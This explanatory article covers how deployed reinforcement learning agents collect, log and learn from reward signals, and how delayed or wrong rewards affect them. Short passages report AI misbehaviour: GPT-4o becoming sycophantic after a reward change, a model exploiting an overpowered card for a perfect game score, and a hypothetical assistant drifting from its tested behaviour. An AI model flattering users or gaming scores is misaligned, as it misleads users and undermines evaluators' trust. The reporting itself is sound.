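# How deployed reinforcement learning agents depend on their reward signal, and how they fail when it is late, wrong or missing

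## What a reward signal is and which deployed agents need one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward signal that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. This method has produced programs that beat champions at Go and steer balloons through the stratosphere, and companies now use it to train large language models.

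In a game or a simulator, the software that runs the game also keeps the score, so the reward is available immediately and without extra work. Agents that work with real users or real machines have no built-in score. Someone has to measure what happened and send the measurement back, and that measurement is only a proxy for what they wanted. Many deployed agents run for months with no reward at all, while others stop improving as soon as the signal fails.

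### A headline, a click and a policy

A news site, for example, may have several candidate headlines and must pick one to show. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, studied the related problem of picking articles at Yahoo. Their algorithm used information about the reader and adjusted its choices after each click or non-click. It drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard algorithm that ignored information about the reader. Bouras, Durand and Khoury (2025), in *Preference-based learning for news headline recommendation*, studied headlines, using 3,305 Facebook posts from the French Canadian newspaper *Le Soleil*.

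The *state* is what the site knows at the moment of choice, such as the hour, the reader's history and the headlines on offer. The *action* is the headline it shows. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. The *reward* might be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The *return* adds up rewards over time, usually counting later ones for less:

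return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with the discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

With γ = 0.9, the return from a reader who clicks today, ignores tomorrow's headline and clicks the day after is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. The goal of learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, as *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) states.

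If today's headline has no effect on tomorrow's state, the site can treat each choice separately, and the return is a single reward. Researchers call this simpler problem a contextual bandit, and both news studies use it. However, a reader who feels tricked by a headline may stay away next week, and the bandit formulation leaves out that later effect.

Researchers often judge a learner by its *regret*, the reward it lost compared with following the best available policy throughout. If that policy would have earned 50 clicks in a thousand visits and the site earned 42, the regret is 8. For the contextual version, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) compares the learner with the best rule from contexts to actions, which is a more demanding standard than the best single headline for everybody. A live site can only estimate the 50, because it has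 no record of what the headlines it didn't show would have earned. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, working in simulation, measured regret against the best policy that any of their algorithms settled on.

So far "reward" has referred to three things that can differ. The first is the *true objective*. The publisher presumably wants readers to come away informed and keep their subscriptions, which no server log records. The second is a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity used in place of the true objective, such as clicks. In the Yahoo experiments of *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), an article's expected payoff equals its click-through rate, so an accurate article and a misleading one with equal click rates are equally good. The third is the number the agent observes. Bouras and colleagues counted clicks for seven days, since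 most arrive in the first week, so their count would miss a click on day nine but include a bot's click on day two. Better logging would fix the count, but it would still measure clicks rather than the true objective.

Bouras and colleagues were wary of over-optimizing a click score, so they trained their model to rank headlines rather than predict click numbers. The ranking still comes from clicks, so clicks remain the proxy.

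### Two ways to learn from the number

*Q-learning* is the older of the two update rules that matter most here. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s,a), of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. After each step it moves that estimate part of the way towards what it has just seen:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the "max" term is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Suppose the current estimate is 0.50, the reader clicks (r = 1), the best estimate in the next state is 0.60, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The new estimate is 0.50 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.50) = 0.604. If the log had lost that click, r would have been 0 and the new estimate 0.504. The rule makes the same update whether the click was lost or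 the reader was uninterested. Because each estimate depends on the estimate for the next state, later updates can carry the error back to the states that led up to it.

*Policy-gradient* methods skip the table of estimates and shift the policy's probabilities directly, making actions that did well more likely. They need some standard of "well". Proximal Policy Optimization, for years the usual choice, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, drops the second network. Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) lists the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 among its successes. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward counts only relative to the group:

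advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Answers above the group average become more likely and those below it less likely, as *COPO* (2025) puts the rule in words.

Suppose a language model writes four headlines for one story, and the site shows each to a comparable slice of readers. The click rates are 8%, 4%, 4% and 4%. The mean is 5%, and the standard deviation is 1.73 percentage points, dividing by group size as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. The best headline's advantage is 3 / 1.73 = +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. An editor who graded the four headlines 1, 0, 0 and 0 would have produced the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. This is useful when rewards come in odd units, but less so when a gap of four points is luck. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the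 model learns nothing from the group.

The update then applies a headline's advantage to each of its tokens (words or pieces of words). A safeguard keeps any one batch from moving the policy too far. In the *DAPO* (2025) version, the objective divides each token's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and gives no further credit once that ratio moves past a narrow band around 1.

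### What reward is for after release

Neither rule has to run once the agent is in service. AlphaGo, the Go program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned nothing during the match. It had a *frozen policy*, which takes in a state and outputs an action without using reward.

An *online learning agent* keeps updating from the rewards it collects in use. Bouras and colleagues simulated one on the *Le Soleil* data. After a warm-up on 90 old headlines, their agent chose one headline a day for 485 days, and each click count arrived a week after the choice. On a day with new feedback the agent retrained its model. On a day with none, including the whole first week, it kept yesterday's model and chose a headline anyway. Acting went on without reward and improvement paused. (What happens when the pause does not end depends on the learning rule, a matter for later.)

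Some systems use reward only to choose among candidates. The *Le Soleil* model scores each available headline, and in its simplest form the agent shows the one with the highest score. The score is a prediction learned from past clicks, so the agent can choose a headline without any clicks from that day. By contrast, a coding agent that writes five programs, runs the tests on each and submits one that passes needs a live signal for every task, even if its policy is frozen.

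With language models, feedback can also go into the text the model reads, while its weights (the learned parameters) stay fixed. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) put a model's earlier answers and their numerical scores into the prompt and asked again. Answers improved as more scored answers accumulated, and the researchers described this as reinforcement learning at the time of use.

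In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores caused the improvement. They kept the earlier attempts in the prompt but flipped the scores, so that the best attempt had the worst score, replaced them with random values, or deleted them. The improvement curve hardly changed on two coding benchmarks and a text-based science simulation. They also ran six models on coding problems with a fixed set of five past attempts. True scores beat all three alternatives (no memory, random scores and flipped scores) in only 14 of the 360 pairings of problem and model. Imitation seems to explain most of the gain. Showing a model earlier programs without scores raised the share of its outputs that matched one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%. The six models are small or mid-sized, and the improvement curves come from just one, so stronger systems may well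 make better use of scores. Still, a rising curve on its own is poor evidence that a model is learning from reward.

Frontier models may still have this problem. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports no improvement over 30 playthroughs of a complex game. In October, Epoch AI added that GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the benchmark now bans. Finding that card does not by itself show that the model learned from one game to the next.

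Feedback appears to help more when the agent turns it into written lessons. In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), a frozen model wrote down a rule after each conversation with a simulated bank customer and searched its rules in later conversations. When told only whether it had succeeded, the model reached 1.6 times the success rate of a version without memory. When it also received the correct actions after each failure, it reached 2.6 times. The researchers' company makes a memory system of this kind, and each of the 97 tasks appeared four times, which favours note-taking. The experiment also had no version that took notes without being told whether it had succeeded, so the 1.6 figure does not separate the value of the reward from the value of keeping notes.

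Last, the reward may go only to people rather than to the agent. For example, staff watch the click rate on a dashboard and order a retraining when it falls. If the dashboard fails, the site behaves exactly as before, but nobody can tell whether it still works.

### The argument for never stopping

*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) criticizes the many companies that collect a usable reward but leave the policy frozen until its performance has visibly declined. The paper calls this habit "train-then-fix". Its term *measurable deployment* covers any agent that lacks the capacity or resources to find an optimal policy but still receives an evaluative reward while deployed.

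Their argument starts from a definition by Abel and colleagues, under which a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents for it never stop learning. Some problems do not, such as checkers, where a program that has provably solved the game gains nothing from further play. They argue that most real settings are too complex for any policy the agent can reach to be the best one everywhere, and that these settings also change. The agent's own choices alter its surroundings, as when recommendations shift readers' tastes. Machines also wear, seasons change, designers revise what they want, and situations come up that training never included. An agent that ignores its reward in such a setting performs worse than it could.

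Behdin and colleagues cite two companies as evidence. Cursor updates its code-completion model from users' acceptances and rejections, and reported 28% higher acceptance with 21% fewer suggestions. The ride service Lyft credited a matching system that learns online with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. As they relay them, neither figure comes from a comparison with the same system retrained once a month, so the figures show that learning from live reward can improve results, but not how continuous the learning has to be. In their own experiment, they simulated a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A learning agent kept the rod upright, while frozen copies of its policy failed as friction grew. On a pendulum without rust, the later copies did just as well as the learner. Behdin and colleagues set the rate of rusting themselves, so the experiment illustrates their argument more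 than it tests it.

They concede that periodic retraining is a learning rule too, but object that people decide when it happens, so human knowledge limits what the agent can adapt to. However, Cursor's cycle of releasing a model and gathering data for the next takes one and a half to two hours, which makes their leading example a series of briefly frozen policies. In practice, "frozen" and "online" agents differ largely in how long they go between updates, and in who or what triggers the next one.

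### The argument for freezing

A long gap gives people time to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that if a language model's weights are fixed, users get the same model that evaluators examined. It gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Users push back when it refuses a request, most of them for legitimate reasons, and over thousands of conversations it comes to refuse less. Even without an attack, the assistant is then no longer the model described in the test report.

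That story is hypothetical, but real models have been trained on bad reward signals. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, noticeably sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Freezing the model between releases did not prevent the problem, because it arrived in an ordinary one-off update. An agent that updated every hour on the same votes would have given people less time to notice it.

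Continual learners are also less stable. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) describe agents that lose old skills while acquiring new ones, agents that gradually lose the ability to learn, and agents whose performance drops suddenly and later recovers. They list ten properties a lifelong learner should have and know of no published evaluation in which one agent shows them all. Even the small headline agent was unstable. When Bouras and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100 random seeds, the resulting models grew further apart in accuracy over time, since a poor early choice also determines what data the agent learns from next.

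Behdin and colleagues reply that frozen policies go stale, which is also a safety risk, and that operators can monitor a learner and keep a fallback policy ready. The first point is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about testing. A stale headline policy still responds to a given state as it did when it was tested, whereas a learner may not. Their case looks strongest where mistakes do little harm and the reward is hard to corrupt. They restrict it to signals that "can be trusted", which excludes many deployments.

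Learning in batches is a middle course that predates this dispute. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes how a fixed policy runs for a while and its logs are used to train a successor. Operators use the same logs to estimate how the successor would perform before they deploy it. The estimate depends on the quality of the logs, which must record what the system showed, how likely it was to show it, and what feedback it received.

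## Recording rewards and matching them to decisions

Keeping such a log is difficult for two reasons. A news site can't record clicks on stories it didn't show. When it does show a story, its server makes the choice, but the reader's browser reports the click later and separately. A Microsoft team built a general system, the Decision Service, to address these difficulties. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes its design, its settings at several companies and the faults the team encountered.

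### One choice, from page load to new model

Microsoft's news portal MSN used the service to pick the top story in parts of its homepage. When a reader opens the page, the server first gathers the context, which consists of the reader's location, the age and past reading topics of a logged-in reader, and a description of each available story. It then chooses a story using the epsilon-greedy method. In 67% of visits it shows the story that the current model rates highest, and in the other 33% it shows a story drawn at random from the whole list. With 30 stories on the list, the top-rated story has a probability of 0.67 + 0.33/30 = 0.681, and every other story has a probability of 0.011. The *propensity* is the probability that the server gave to the story it showed.

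The site loses some clicks by showing the random picks, but without them it would collect no evidence about stories the model rates poorly, and a mistaken low rating could last indefinitely.

When the software chooses an action, it records the context, the action and the propensity under an *event key*, an identifier unique to that decision. If it chooses at 9:00 and the reader clicks at 9:04, the browser reports a reward of 1 with the same key. A separate component, the Join Service, matches the reward to the record. It holds each record open for a fixed time, the *join window*, which MSN set to ten minutes. If no reward has arrived by 9:10, it fills in a default, usually 0. It then closes the record and passes the finished example (context, action, reward, propensity) to the learner.

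The learner updates its model from each example and saves the result under a new ID. MSN's servers fetched a fresh model every five minutes, so a click at 9:04 could change the page for other readers starting at about 9:10 or 9:15.

Engineers can also use the event key to rerun a day's traffic offline and get exactly the same decisions, because the software records which model made each choice and feeds the key into the random number generator that picks the story. When one MSN model performed badly, the team used such a rerun to rule out the rest of the pipeline and trace the fault to the learning software, which had reset its range of allowed predictions to one that did not fit MSN's rewards.

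In a two-week A/B test, which splits readers at random between two versions, the learning system raised click-through by more than 25% over the editors' ordering on one segment of the page, and by 5.3% on a second segment with ten times the traffic. Visits per reader and time per visit held steady or improved, which is some evidence that the extra clicks did not come from clickbait. These tests compared the system with human editors, so they don't measure how much the careful logging contributed.

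Language-model agents can divide the work in the same way. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), the user's next message serves as feedback on the agent's previous answer. A second model scores that answer while the agent writes its next one, and training runs separately from both, so users don't have to wait for training.

### What the propensity is for

With propensities in the log, operators can estimate how well a policy would have done without running it. The simplest method is *inverse propensity scoring*. It keeps the logged decisions in which the new policy would have made the same choice, divides each reward by its propensity, and averages over all N decisions in the log:

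estimated value = (1/N) × Σ (reward / propensity), summed over the matching decisions

Suppose that on each of 1,000 visits, the site showed sports with probability 0.9 and politics with probability 0.1. It showed sports 900 times and got 45 clicks, and politics 100 times and got 8. For a policy that always shows sports, the estimate is (45 / 0.9) / 1,000 = 0.05 clicks per visit. For a policy that always shows politics, it is (8 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.08. Each politics click counts ten times because the site showed politics on only a tenth of the visits.

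Now suppose the log records every click correctly but records 0.2 for politics by mistake. The estimate becomes (8 / 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.04, and sports appears to be the better choice.

In this example, dividing clicks by showings would have worked too, since 45/900 is 0.05 and 8/100 is 0.08. The propensity becomes necessary when the probability of showing each story differs between readers. Suppose younger readers click 10% of the time and older readers 2% of the time, whatever the story. The site has 1,000 visits from each group, and shows sports to 900 of the younger readers and 100 of the older ones, with politics for the rest. Sports gets 90 + 2 = 92 clicks in 1,000 showings, and politics gets 10 + 18 = 28. Sports looks more than three times as good, although both stories are equally popular within each group. Inverse propensity scoring gives (90/0.9 + 2/0.1) / 2,000 = 0.06 for sports and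 (10/0.1 + 18/0.9) / 2,000 = 0.06 for politics.

The delivery company DoorDash ran into a similar distortion. *Accelerating experimentation at DoorDash with a multi-armed bandit platform* (Huang and Weinstein, 2025) describes a system that divides traffic among several versions of a feature and typically recalculates the split once a day. At first, the system compared versions by their average results over the whole experiment. A version that had received most of its traffic in a good period therefore looked better than it was, and the system's recommendations disagreed with ordinary A/B tests running alongside it. To correct this, DoorDash compared each version with a control version in the same period, then combined the results across periods.

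Inverse propensity scoring produces noisy estimates. The politics estimate of 0.08 rests on eight clicks. Chance could easily have made that five or eleven, which would have changed the estimate to 0.05 or 0.11. At MSN, one click on a rarely shown story with a propensity of 0.011 would count about 90 times. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, point out that if a log covers five messages sent equally often, a fixed policy matches only about a fifth of the logged decisions.

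Another option, which needs no propensities, is to train a model to predict the reward of every action and average its predictions. Lee and colleagues tried this on public click logs from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, where they knew that the policy's true click rate was 0.00420. The prediction method gave a 95% interval of 0.00438 to 0.00474, which was about twenty times narrower than the propensity-based intervals but missed the true value that they contained. Their main estimator, called "doubly robust", starts from the predictions and corrects them with propensity-weighted rewards. It is unbiased if either the prediction model or the propensities are right, so an accurate log still helps.

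A good log also makes efficient use of data. An A/B test of a policy uses only the visits in which that policy was running, whereas each logged decision helps evaluate every policy that would have made the same choice. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that evaluating a billion policies this way takes as much data as 21 A/B tests. This holds only if every relevant action had some chance of appearing, because the log contains no rewards to reweight for a story with a propensity of zero.

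### How the log goes wrong

Agarwal and his co-workers sort the failures they had seen into four classes: bias, incorrect data collection, changes in the environment, and monitoring too weak to show what went wrong. Bias arises when a system never tries its unfavoured actions, or when rewards arrive faster for some actions than for others. The researchers add that companies rarely publish such failures, so their own measurements are valuable.

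One experiment used a day of MSN's log to measure the effect of bad data. It used 80% of the log for training and 20% for testing, and introduced one fault at a time into the training data. It then compared a policy's performance, as estimated from the faulty training data, with its performance on the clean test data. With no fault, the two figures agreed to within 5%.

| Fault in the training log | Gap between predicted and tested performance |
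|---|---|
| Browsing history replaced by default values in 20% of records | 1.2 times |
| Clicks on the two most popular stories arrive before the rest | 1.3 times |
| Readers' demographic data deleted | 2.4 times |
| Another story overrides the choice in 10% of records, with the old probability kept | 3.0 times |
| A marker for the chosen story slips into the context | 8.7 times |

MSN's editors sometimes lock a breaking story into the top slot, overriding the model's choice. A typical system then logs the story readers saw with the probability the model gave to the story it had chosen. The Decision Service avoids this mismatch by recording the model's choice before any later rule can replace it.

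The largest error comes from training on information that exists only after the choice. A model trained with a marker for the chosen story learns to rely on it, but the marker is absent when the model has to choose. Browsing history can cause a milder form of this problem if the log stores a pointer to a database entry instead of a copy, because the entry may include things the reader did after the decision by the time the learner loads it. These error sizes come from simulated faults on one day at one site and would differ elsewhere, but in this test a wrong probability did far more damage than a partly missing history.

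News policies went out of date quickly in the same data. A policy that learned from one day's log earned 73% as many clicks the next day as a policy trained on that day's data, and 46% as many the day after. This is better evidence for frequent updates than the Cursor and Lyft figures because it includes a comparison with a model that was not updated, though few subjects change as fast as the news. Many online learners adjust less as data accumulate, so MSN reset the learning rate every day to keep its learner responsive. The reset did little harm, since in a replay of one day the restarted learner overtook the editors' ordering after 65,000 decisions, or about a minute of traffic at a thousand requests a second.

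### How long to wait for a reward

A click arrives at a definite moment, whereas the absence of a click never does. Somebody has to decide when to stop waiting.

Suppose a clickbait story gets 6 clicks per 100 showings, all within a minute, and a long report gets 8, arriving one a minute for eight minutes. A system that counts only the clicks from the first two minutes records 6 for the clickbait and 2 for the report. The error is worse if the learner updates on each click as it arrives, because it also weights recent examples more heavily. In the MSN simulation, the gap grew from 1.3 times to 1.7 times when the learning rate stayed constant.

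The Decision Service deals with this by holding every record for the same length of time. After ten minutes the clickbait has 6 clicks and the report has 8, regardless of which clicks arrived first. The wait delays updates to the policy. When the join window was cut to one second and the model was updated after every event, the whole loop from reward to updated policy took 7.3 seconds, so nearly all of the lag at MSN was deliberate waiting.

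Waiting the same amount of time for every reward still misses those that arrive too late. If the report's 8 clicks come two and a half minutes apart, only 4 of them arrive within ten minutes, and the clickbait again scores higher. A later click can't be matched because its record has already closed with a default of 0. In advertising, where the awaited reward is often a purchase, *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) calls such a record a "fake negative".

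*Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Li, 2022) describes how Microsoft turned the research system into a commercial product, Personalizer. Customers set the window and the default reward themselves, according to Microsoft's *Configure Personalizer learning loop*. Personalizer logs rewards that arrive after the window but doesn't learn from them, so a customer can still count the late ones. If several rewards arrive for one decision, Personalizer either adds them up or keeps only the earliest, and keeping the earliest guards against duplicate reports. Changing the window resets the model and retrains it on the last two days of data. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2023 and set the service's retirement for 1 October 2026.

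The same choice arises in newer systems on very different timescales. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) reproduces the training loop of Cursor's code-completion model with open software. If a programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds, or starts another edit, the editor reports a rejection. A programmer who reads a long suggestion for twelve seconds before accepting it would therefore be recorded as rejecting it. It is unclear how often this happens, because RLinf had too few live users and used another language model to supply the rewards in its reported experiment.

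Purchases take far longer. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) uses a shopping dataset that counts a purchase if it follows the click within three days, while the model updates every fifteen minutes. Rewards can also be withdrawn. The dataset contains 3.7 million purchases and 2.0 million refunds, so a system that records a reward at the moment of sale will often have to cancel it.

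A short reward window can reverse the ranking of actions. Lee and colleagues at the marketplace company Thumbtack studied a system that chose among about five push notifications. Rewards collected on the day of sending tended to be higher for messages that led to fewer conversions over 30 days. With a wider window, messages with higher rewards tended to lead to more conversions. Five messages are too few to prove much, but in a later live test that sent 10% of its messages at random, a one-day reward would again have promoted messages of middling or poor long-run value.

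The obvious response is a longer window, but then the model learns from old behaviour. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe a way round this at the advertising platform Kwai, which wants to know whether a click will lead to a purchase within 30 days. Its system closes each click record after one hour and does not treat the missing purchases as final. Instead it uses the relation

share buying within one hour = share buying within 30 days × fraction of those buyers who buy in the first hour

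If 4 clicks in 1,000 lead to a purchase within the hour, and half of all eventual buyers buy that fast, the 30-day rate is 8 in 1,000. The system uses later purchases to train a small model of delays, which estimates the fraction of buyers who buy within the hour. It doesn't update the main purchase model with them, so it doesn't have to retrieve a click record from three weeks ago.

The delays must also be corrected, because today's sales make buyers look faster than they are. If a campaign began five days ago, no purchase can yet have come six days after a click. Li and colleagues therefore weight each possible delay by the number of purchases they expected from the clicks made that many days earlier. They tested the system on 10% of traffic for eight days and counted results only after the 30-day windows had closed. Conversions rose by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9% over a model that already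 made a simpler correction for delay, and Kwai then moved all its traffic to the new system. TWICE predicts purchases for an ad auction and is not a reinforcement learner, but a bandit could use such an estimate where it would otherwise record a zero. The method still depends on future delays resembling past ones, and it misses purchases made after day 30.

### Releasing a model and taking it back

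The Decision Service stores every model under an ID, which operators can use to return to an earlier one. To help them decide when to do so, the learner applies inverse propensity scoring to each example as it arrives and shows on a dashboard how the current policy compares with a simple alternative, such as always choosing the editors' first story. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that software could roll back a policy automatically when it falls too far behind the alternative. In 2016 several of their customers were planning alerts of this kind, but none had them in production.

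Such an alarm uses the same log as the learner, so it can miss errors in that log. If the propensities are wrong, the comparison is wrong too, and restoring last week's model does not repair the data that will train next week's. An A/B test is a useful second check because it compares two random groups of users and needs no propensities from the bandit. The music service Spotify still tests each version of its bandits this way, as a whole system, according to its *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation*. RLinf's design likewise puts an A/B test between training and release. Microsoft's Personalizer offered a more cautious way to start, with a mode in which the model learned from live traffic while the service kept returning the customer's existing choice.

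Repairing bad data requires stored events as well as an old model. The message queues behind the Decision Service could replay up to seven days of events, so after a crash the learner reloaded its last saved model and processed the events received since that save.

### Rewards that somebody has to measure

A website can collect clicks with little effort because the browser reports them, but a machine in a building or warehouse produces no reward until someone installs an instrument that measures whether its results are good or bad.

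For a cooling plant, that instrument can be an energy meter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes trials from 2022 at two commercial buildings, run with the building-management provider Trane Technologies. The reward was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step. An agent could maximize it by switching the cooling off, so limits on comfort and safety had to come from outside the reward.

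It was harder to tell whether a good result came from the controller's decisions or from mild weather. The learning controller and the existing one alternated daily, and the researchers compared days with similar weather. Each trial lasted about three months, with daily retraining. The survey classes the two trials as field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's well-known data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) similarly finds that evidence from deployment lags behind the development of algorithms.

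Robots seldom have anything as simple as a meter to measure success. Developers often train a second network, called a success classifier, to judge from images whether, for example, a plug sits properly in its socket. In *PAKT* (2026), the classifier takes images from cameras on the robot's wrist and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 if the score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Raising this threshold would reward fewer failures but reject more real successes. Each of the four assembly tasks has its own classifier because success looks different in each.

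The robot also needs a way to reset the task, because after a successful insertion the part is in the slot and the next attempt can't begin until someone takes it out. *ENPIRE* (2026) automates this step for a robot that installs graphics cards. A reset routine finds the motherboard and slot in the camera images, grips the card, checks the torque to confirm the grip, pulls the card out and carries it to a parking position. Other routines detect failures and retry. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) uses two policies on a cheap robot arm, each of which undoes the other's work, and a camera-based success detector. It also records the time and human intervention each attempt requires, because the usual practice of counting attempts treats an 18-second attempt and a 48-second attempt as equal, even if a person had to step in at the end of the second.

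In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on 16 two-armed robots that restocked groceries, brewed tea, mixed cocktails, made juice and packed shoes. Each episode ends in success, failure or a timeout, and only success earns a reward of 1. The longer tasks take three to five minutes at 30 control steps a second, so the robot takes 5,400 to 9,000 steps for each reward. An operator can take over if a robot gets into trouble. The log then stores the operator's movements along with the robot's, and the whole episode gets one final label, so a success may be partly the operator's work.

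The robots upload complete episodes to a central learner, which sends back a new policy every 50 training steps. After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours of data, the average score across the eight tasks was 95%. On the four long tasks it was 91%, up from 79% before this live training. Human evaluators scored the long tasks and gave half marks for a step that needed a second try, so the 95% is not a plain success rate.

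*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes the record-keeping for a larger fleet of 96 robots. Each request for an action identifies the robot's station, the running program, the episode and the step, and each reply adds the version of the policy that produced it. These identifiers serve the same purpose as the event key. If a robot's program crashes, the replacement program gets a new identity, and the system discards the unfinished episode and any reply meant for the old program. Some robot in the fleet failed every 22 minutes on average, but the fleet lost only 1.3% of total robot time to faults.

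This fleet learned by imitating its own successful episodes rather than by reinforcement learning, but it still depended on a reward-like label. An operator had to mark each episode as a success or a failure before the system could use it. When the system searched for the cause of a failure, it skipped the last third of a second before the recorded end, in case the signal had come late. Success at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3% without new expert demonstrations. People still had to reset the scenes and label the results. Each robot delivered an episode about every four minutes, so the full fleet produced about 24 episodes a minute for them to judge.

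## What late rewards do to learning

Late rewards can cause two different problems. When a shoe-packing robot receives a single reward after thousands of movements, it is hard to tell which movement mattered. Researchers call finding the responsible action *credit assignment*. A news site's reward may take a week to arrive, but the event key ties it to one headline, so the site only has to wait. Researchers call this problem *delayed feedback*.

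### Waiting for a labelled reward

Suppose a site makes 1,000 decisions an hour and every result takes exactly one week to arrive. It makes 168,000 decisions before it receives its first reward, and from then on it is always missing the latest 168,000 results. The number of missing results matters more than the length of the wait. The *Le Soleil* agent also waited a week, but it chose one headline a day, so it was never missing more than about seven results.

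Now suppose the site chooses between two headlines with steady click rates of 5% and 4%. With no results for the first week, it shows each of them half the time and loses 840 clicks compared with always showing the better one (84,000 showings of the worse headline × 0.01). After that, about a day's worth of results is enough to tell the two apart, and the loss from the delay stops growing. Over a year the better headline would earn about 438,000 clicks, so the week's delay loses about 0.2% of them.

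Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved that this holds generally when rewards are random but their averages never change:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ (gap × most results missing at once)

The sum is over the available actions. An action's gap is the best action's average reward minus its own, and the second factor counts only that action's missing results.

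The proof wraps an ordinary bandit algorithm, designed for immediate rewards, in a second program that keeps a queue of received results for each headline. When the algorithm picks headline A, the wrapper gives it the next stored result for A. The algorithm then updates and picks again, and may make many such choices between two real visits. If it picks a headline whose queue is empty, the wrapper shows that headline to readers until a result comes back. If click rates are fixed, it doesn't matter which of A's results the algorithm receives, so it learns just as it would without delay.

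With the wrapper, the delay leads to surplus showings. An algorithm that begins by trying each headline once would make the wrapper show one headline for the whole first week and the other for the whole second week. The worse headline gets at most 168,000 surplus showings, which lose 1,680 clicks. Joulani and colleagues also give a version that needs no queues. It uses UCB1, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the average of any action with few results. This version counts only the results that have arrived, and the delay adds the same kind of term to its regret.

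If delays vary at random, the largest number of results missing at any one time stays close to the average delay, measured in decisions. For an average delay of 168,000 decisions and a year of traffic, the formula for the expected maximum gives an upper bound of about 171,300 missing results.

The proof requires the delay to be independent of the result. Clicks and non-clicks break this condition unless the system holds every record for the same length of time, as the Decision Service does.

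*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) reduced the extra term to the largest number of missing results multiplied by the average gap across all actions. In the 2013 term, the multiplier could be as large as the sum of the gaps. In the example, the average gap is 0.005, so the new term is 840 clicks, the same as the loss from an even split. With 30 stories, it would be 30 times smaller than the older one. A known lower bound for constant delays has the same form, so no algorithm can improve on this term by more than a constant factor.

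### When rewards follow no fixed pattern

A steady click rate is a strong assumption for news. At the other extreme, theorists assume nothing about the rewards and let an opponent choose them all in advance. They call these rewards *adversarial*, although the results cover any pattern of change, hostile or not. They still measure the learner against the best single choice over the whole period.

Queues fail here because yesterday's result for headline A may be a poor guide to how A performs today. Joulani and colleagues instead run several copies of the learner. After making a decision, a copy waits for the result before making another. If a visit comes while every copy is waiting, the system starts a new copy. With a delay of three decisions, it needs four copies. The first handles decisions 1, 5, 9 and so on, the second handles 2, 6, 10 and so on, and each copy gets the result of its last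 decision before it chooses again.

No copy ever experiences a delay, but each learns from only a fraction of the traffic. If at most G results are missing at once, there are G + 1 copies. Write f(n) for the regret bound of the undelayed learner after n decisions. The bound for the whole system is then

(G + 1) × f( n / (G + 1) )

For many learners, f grows like the square root of n, so the bound with G missing results is √(G + 1) times the bound without delay. Three missing results double the bound, and 168,000 make it about 410 times as large. With 168,000 missing, each copy also makes only 52 decisions a year.

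The 2013 paper therefore concluded that delay adds to regret when rewards are random and multiplies it when they are adversarial. It had no proof that bandit algorithms could not do better. Work from 2019 onwards replaced the multiplication by a sum, and Schlisselberg and colleagues give the regret in its current form, leaving out constants and logarithms:

√(K × T) + √D

K is the number of actions, T is the number of decisions, and D is the sum of the delays. A lower bound of the same form shows that both terms are necessary.

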